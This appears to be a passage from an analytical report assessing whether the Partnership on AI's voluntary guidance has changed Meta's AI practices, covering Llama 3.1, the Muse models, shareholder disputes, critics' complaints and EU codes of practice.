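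The November checklist is also less demanding than the 2023 draft. Internal safety testing was a baseline practice in 2023, whereas the checklist describes it as something providers "can" do. PAI now presents restrictive licences as an option, but one that conflicts with open-source norms and might drive users towards models with fewer restrictions and perhaps weaker safeguards. The checklist for open models omits data workers' pay, human rights and environmental impact, all of which remain in the longer guidance online.

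On the other hand, PAI is more candid about what is technically possible. It acknowledges that research on safeguards that survive fine-tuning is at an early stage, and that developers can't yet build a watermark into a language model's weights. Companies can follow this advice, unlike the 2023 baseline on safety features.

PAI advised Meta and also drew on its work. The checklist recommends that providers give developers safety tools, and uses Meta's Purple Llama project as its example. The project includes Llama Guard, a model that other developers can use to filter risky content. The checklist also links to Meta's March 2024 submission to the US agency.

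### Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, twelve days after PAI's report with GitHub. The largest version has 405 billion parameters. Meta's safety post for the release mentions PAI, and the model card, which describes the model and its testing, calls Meta an active member of PAI and two other groups. These references don't show whether Meta used the Deployment Guidance.

Llama 3.1 counts as open access because Meta published the weights. Its capability is harder to classify. Mark Zuckerberg called the largest version the first "frontier-level" open model, but he meant that it was about as good as the best closed models. PAI's frontier category is for models significantly more capable than that. This difference and PAI's use of Llama as an example make "advanced" the better category. The choice is still uncertain, because PAI tells developers to pick the higher category when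 a model doesn't fit neatly into one. Classifying Llama 3.1 as frontier would have meant restricting access at first.

The table compares the main 2023 recommendations for advanced open models with what Meta documented in the model card and the accompanying technical paper.

| PAI's recommendation | What Meta documented for Llama 3.1 |
| --- | --- |
| Publish the model's "key ingredients" | Size, architecture and computing power; only a general description of the training data |
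| Test for dangerous uses, with outside help | Red teaming with subject experts; tests of help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons |
| Consult independent auditors | No independent audit described |
| Build in safeguards that are hard to remove | Safety training, plus separate filters such as Llama Guard 3 that developers can leave out |
| Prohibit harmful uses in the licence | A licence with an acceptable use policy |
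| Provide ways to report problems | Channels for reporting bad outputs, security bugs and policy violations |
| Measure environmental impact | An estimated 11,390 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions from training, before counting renewable energy purchases |

Meta did well on disclosure and testing. Its weapons test was close to the marginal-risk approach that PAI had recommended to the US government. Meta compared people planning an attack using only the internet with people who also had Llama, and found that the model made no significant improvement. The main gaps were the missing audit and sparse information about training data. The safeguards also fell short of PAI's baseline, but so would those of any other open model at the time.

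### The Muse models

In April 2026 Meta took a different approach with Muse Spark, the first model in its Muse family, and did not publish the weights. People could use the model through the Meta AI app and website, and selected partners could use an API, which PAI would class as restricted access. If Muse Spark counts as a frontier model, Meta released it in the way PAI recommends, and all 22 guidelines apply, including the pre-systems card and outside evaluation. Keeping the weights private also has commercial advantages, so the decision is only weak evidence that Meta was following PAI's advice.

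PAI's caution matters more for any Muse model that Meta opens. Muse Spark can use tools and coordinate several AI agents, so it arguably meets the criterion about taking actions, even if other companies' models are better. On that reading, Meta should begin with restricted access and publish a model's weights only after showing that its safeguards work. But PAI hasn't specified how long the restricted period should last or what safeguards would be adequate, so Meta could open a model after a few weeks and still plausibly claim to have followed the guidance.

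## Whether the Partnership has changed what Meta does

Meta has belonged to PAI for ten years and has often done things that PAI recommends. Evidence that PAI caused any of this varies in strength. The weakest is that Meta takes part by paying, attending meetings and joining working groups. The evidence is a little stronger if Meta cites PAI's advice when explaining a decision, and stronger still if Meta adopts a recommendation in a way that outsiders can check. But companies sometimes adopt advice they were going to follow anyway. The strongest evidence would be that Meta did something it wouldn't have done without PAI, and showing that would require knowing what Meta had planned beforehand or why it changed its plans.

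### PAI's own account

The Partnership on AI (PAI) makes fairly modest claims about Meta. In its anniversary timeline, PAI writes that in 2022 Google DeepMind "adopts" its recommendations on data enrichment, the human work of labelling and preparing training data, and Meta "cites" its publication norms for the release of OPT-175B. PAI does not claim that the norms changed how Meta released the model.

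According to PAI, 16 organisations, including Meta, "reported on their adoption" of the Synthetic Media Framework in 2024. The organisations were describing their own work, and Meta's case study was about rewording a label after users complained. Meta wrote the case study because of PAI, but writing it didn't change the labels.

PAI may also have influenced Meta indirectly. It traces the idea for C2PA, the industry group behind Content Credentials, to conversations at its 2019 partner meeting. If so, some of the outside pressure on Meta to put hidden signals in AI images began at PAI. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) credits Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and The New York Times with starting the project in 2020 that became C2PA. Both accounts can be true, since those companies could have developed an idea first discussed at PAI's meeting. PAI would then deserve part of the credit for C2PA,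 and a smaller part for what Meta did with it.

The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* covers events, 13 new Partners and three reports on AI agents, but it does not measure whether members changed their conduct.

### How Meta uses its membership

Meta mentions PAI to regulators and investors as well as in its safety post for Llama 3.1. In its March 2024 submission to the US agency studying open models, Meta called the Deployment Guidance one of the most "comprehensive, nuanced, and inclusive frameworks" for developing and releasing models openly. It asked the agency for feedback, hoping that official guidance would draw on PAI's. It also quoted praise of PAI from Joelle Pineau, whom it identified as both a Meta vice president and vice-chair of PAI's board. Meta had also helped write the guidance. It disclosed these connections, and the guidance may well deserve the praise, but the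 endorsement was not independent.

According to the submission, Meta published a demonstration and a paper for Audiobox, an audio generator that people could use to imitate someone's voice, but gave only a small group of researchers access to the model. It also held back a model that decodes images from brain activity. These decisions fit PAI's 2021 advice to limit or stage the release of unusually risky research. However, Meta attributed the Audiobox decision to the danger of impersonation, not to PAI's advice. It also wrote that it decides each release case by case, because fixed processes soon go out of date. Under that policy, Meta's decisions can often match PAI's guidance without Meta being bound by it.

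In the spring of 2024 Meta also cited its work with PAI when it opposed a shareholder proposal. A group of investors wanted an annual report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation, including how Meta would measure whether its countermeasures worked. In the proxy statement for its annual meeting, Meta (2024) recommended voting against the proposal. It listed its existing measures, including fact-checking, labels, its work with PAI on the Framework, and the Deepfake Detection Challenge, and concluded that the report was unnecessary.

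The proposal received 16.73% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation at Meta*. Open MIC, one of the groups behind the proposal, said in *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META* that most independent shareholders supported it. Both can be right because Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes. He held 61% of the total votes, according to another shareholder proposal that year.

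This episode is awkward for PAI because the investors were asking for the kind of measurement that would help show whether the Framework works, and Meta cited its work on the Framework as one reason not to provide it. But Meta mentioned PAI in only part of one sentence of a long reply, and it would almost certainly have opposed the proposal anyway.

The same proxy statement describes Meta's membership in the Global Network Initiative, which involves more scrutiny. Meta has belonged since 2013 to this alliance of companies and civil society groups concerned with free expression and privacy, which assesses its member companies. In 2022 the initiative examined Meta's policies and specific cases in which governments had asked Meta to take down content. Its board found that Meta had made "good faith efforts" to apply the initiative's principles, with improvement over time. That standard is lenient,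 but someone other than Meta did examine its conduct. PAI does not seem to have published a comparable assessment.

### The complaint that PAI gives companies legitimacy

Some of PAI's harshest critics worked at one of its member organisations, the MIT Media Lab. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher there, argued in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019) that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid laws that would ban or seriously restrict profitable technologies. In his account, companies could accept voluntary principles or mild laws requiring technical adjustments.

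Ochigame's main example from PAI concerned a California bill that abolished cash bail and expanded the use of algorithms to help decide whom to jail before trial. In November 2018, PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on the bill. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed any use of these algorithms and objected that PAI's draft treated the algorithms' flaws as a technical problem. One colleague wrote in an email that nonprofits had no power in PAI and that their membership "practically ends up serving a legitimating function".

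PAI did change the statement, adding that many experts believe no one should be detained on the basis of a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considered this a meek and easy concession, because none of the major companies in PAI sold risk-scoring tools. Facial recognition would be a harder test, since all five of the companies that announced PAI were in that business.

PAI's record in 2020 fits this argument quite well. It publicly opposed PATTERN, an algorithm that the US Bureau of Prisons was using to help decide which prisoners to release early during the pandemic. It published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology, as VentureBeat (2020) reported. PAI may have stayed neutral to protect the companies, or because its members, who included both sellers of facial recognition and groups campaigning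 to ban it, were unlikely to agree. Either way, Facebook had no PAI position on facial recognition to follow or ignore.

Nonprofits have some power in PAI, contrary to the claim that they have none. They hold half the seats on its board, and the Media Lab's objections led to a change. But nonprofit directors, like company directors, are barred from dictating a project's conclusions, so those seats would not have let the Media Lab rewrite the draft. Ochigame and colleagues urged the lab to leave PAI, but it stayed, and PAI still listed it as a Partner in 2025.

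*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), a paper comparing the technology industry's influence on academics with that of tobacco companies, quotes the same email as if it were the conclusion of PAI's members in general. The email gave one researcher's opinion, so the paper should not count as a second source. Ochigame's article does not examine Facebook's conduct as a member either. It mentions Facebook as a founder of PAI and includes its ethics projects in a list of corporate initiatives.

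### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined PAI hoping to change how companies behave. It wrote at the time that it wanted to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" and that ethical principles could only be a first step. It resigned about a year later, in October 2020, saying that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It also thought that civil society's role in PAI was shrinking, and it wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, which it recognised PAI would not support.

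Access Now's complaint was about member companies in general, and it didn't name Facebook or give examples of advice that any company had ignored. It had spent only a year in PAI, and the disagreement over facial recognition gave it a separate reason to leave. Still, it had seen PAI from the inside and had joined hoping to find the opposite.

Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, told VentureBeat that PAI had been running programmes for only two years and needed more time to change industry practice. Lyons said that companies had already made some "incremental choices" because of PAI, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in the deepfake contest. This is weak evidence that PAI influenced Facebook, which had launched the contest itself. Lyons also mentioned PAI's work on fairness and transparency but would not name the companies involved, so outsiders cannot check whether PAI influenced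 them.

VentureBeat also named several rights groups that belonged to PAI at the time. The American Civil Liberties Union and Data & Society were still on PAI's 2025 list of Partners, but Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were not. Groups leave for many reasons, including a lack of staff time, so their absence only slightly supports Access Now's complaint about the role of civil society.

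### Facebook's Responsible AI team

Karen Hao's investigation of Facebook, *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021), focused on Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. The Partnership on AI (PAI) had announced his appointment to Facebook's seat on its board on 7 November 2018. The article is not about PAI, but it helps to show how far Candela could have acted on PAI's advice.

In April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, Candela set up a small team to study how Facebook's algorithms affect society. It later became part of a larger team called Responsible AI. Some people involved hoped it would eventually be able to stop projects that violated its guidelines. In September 2018, while President Trump was accusing Facebook of bias against conservatives, Zuckerberg met Candela and made bias in AI the team's priority. PAI announced Candela's appointment seven weeks later.

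The team developed Fairness Flow, a tool that measures a model's accuracy for different groups of people. But Facebook did not require its news feed and advertising teams to use it, and still tied pay to engagement and growth. Hao also found that no team had the job of changing the recommendation systems to limit misinformation. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who worked with Facebook on manipulated images and video, said the company would "always do just enough to be able to put the press release out".

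Facebook disputed parts of this account. A spokesperson said that it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do", not to protect growth, and that many teams shared the work on misinformation. Hao relied partly on anonymous former employees, who may have been unusually unhappy with the company. But the article reports no denial that fairness testing was largely optional, which is the most important point for PAI. If Facebook's head of responsible AI could not make product teams run a test, PAI advice that reached them through the same person probably had little effect, though it could still have helped employees who already wanted to act.

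Hao's evidence is now more than five years old, and Meta has reorganised since. The shareholders behind the 2024 proposal wrote that in November 2023 Meta split up the team responsible for preventing harm from its AI. Pineau had become PAI's vice-chair a month earlier.

### What participants thought of voluntary guidance

Leibowicz studied the question from PAI's side, interviewing 23 people. Thirteen came from organisations involved in the deepfake contest or the Synthetic Media Framework, and ten were policymakers who had taken no part in either. Leibowicz led both projects for PAI and discusses this conflict of interest at length in the paper.

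One civil society participant said that PAI was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but there was "just enough distance". The participant thought PAI would lose its identity if it did too much for industry. Others were more worried about enforcement. An industry employee who had worked on voluntary commitments called them "not effective at motivating action of any kind". Another thought they were an important first step towards agreement, which lawmakers could later build on.

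PAI addresses concerns about its funding with rules on unrestricted gifts, board seats and project decisions, which limit companies' influence over it. But the rules give PAI no power over a company that ignores its advice, and PAI's public account of its governance mentions no penalty for doing so. Evidence that the rules protect its independence therefore does not show that Meta acts on PAI's advice.

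Meta was one of the 18 institutions involved in the two projects. Leibowicz kept the interviewees anonymous, so it is unclear whether any of them worked at Meta. Several people declined to take part because of employer restrictions. The interviews are good evidence of how participants saw PAI, but Leibowicz did not track changes in Meta's products.

### Two European codes

In 2025 PAI helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for models such as Llama. Meta declined to sign it that July. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which had announced PAI with Facebook, all signed.

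PAI's involvement was not enough to persuade Meta to sign the code. It would be unfair to call this a failure of PAI's influence, though, because many organisations contributed to the code, and helping to draft it is different from persuading members to sign. Meta could also value PAI's advice and still object to particular legal terms.

A year later Meta agreed to sign the separate EU code on labelling AI content, which was closer to what it already did. PAI may have helped make labelling routine at Meta, but the AI Act also gave Meta a legal reason to sign.

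### PAI's planned progress reports

PAI seems to recognise that it needs better evidence. For its second decade, it wants "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept", and it has announced two projects to provide that evidence. The Global AI Progress Hub will be a public tracker where organisations describe their actions, progress and outcomes. An annual Measures of Progress report will assess whether those actions produce real-world results. A working group that includes people from outside PAI's membership will guide the report's methods.

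The Hub alone would mostly add more self-reporting. Meta could enter the number of posts it labels, which it already publishes, without saying how many it misses. PAI invites organisations to contribute but hasn't said that Partners must. The annual report could be much more valuable if PAI used it to check companies' entries against outside tests such as Indicator's audits. But PAI describes the report as an account of the whole field, so it may not give separate results for Meta.

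To learn whether its advice changes what companies do, PAI would also need to record their practices before it publishes a recommendation, and then compare members with non-members. Indicator's March 2026 audit allows a crude comparison. LinkedIn, owned by the Partner Microsoft, did no better at labelling than Pinterest, which is not on PAI's 2025 list of Partners. Instagram did far worse than either. A handful of platforms is too few to show whether PAI helps on average, but membership alone evidently doesn't produce good labelling. PAI could learn more by asking Meta which internal decisions PAI's advice had changed, and it could publish the answers in enough detail for others to check them.
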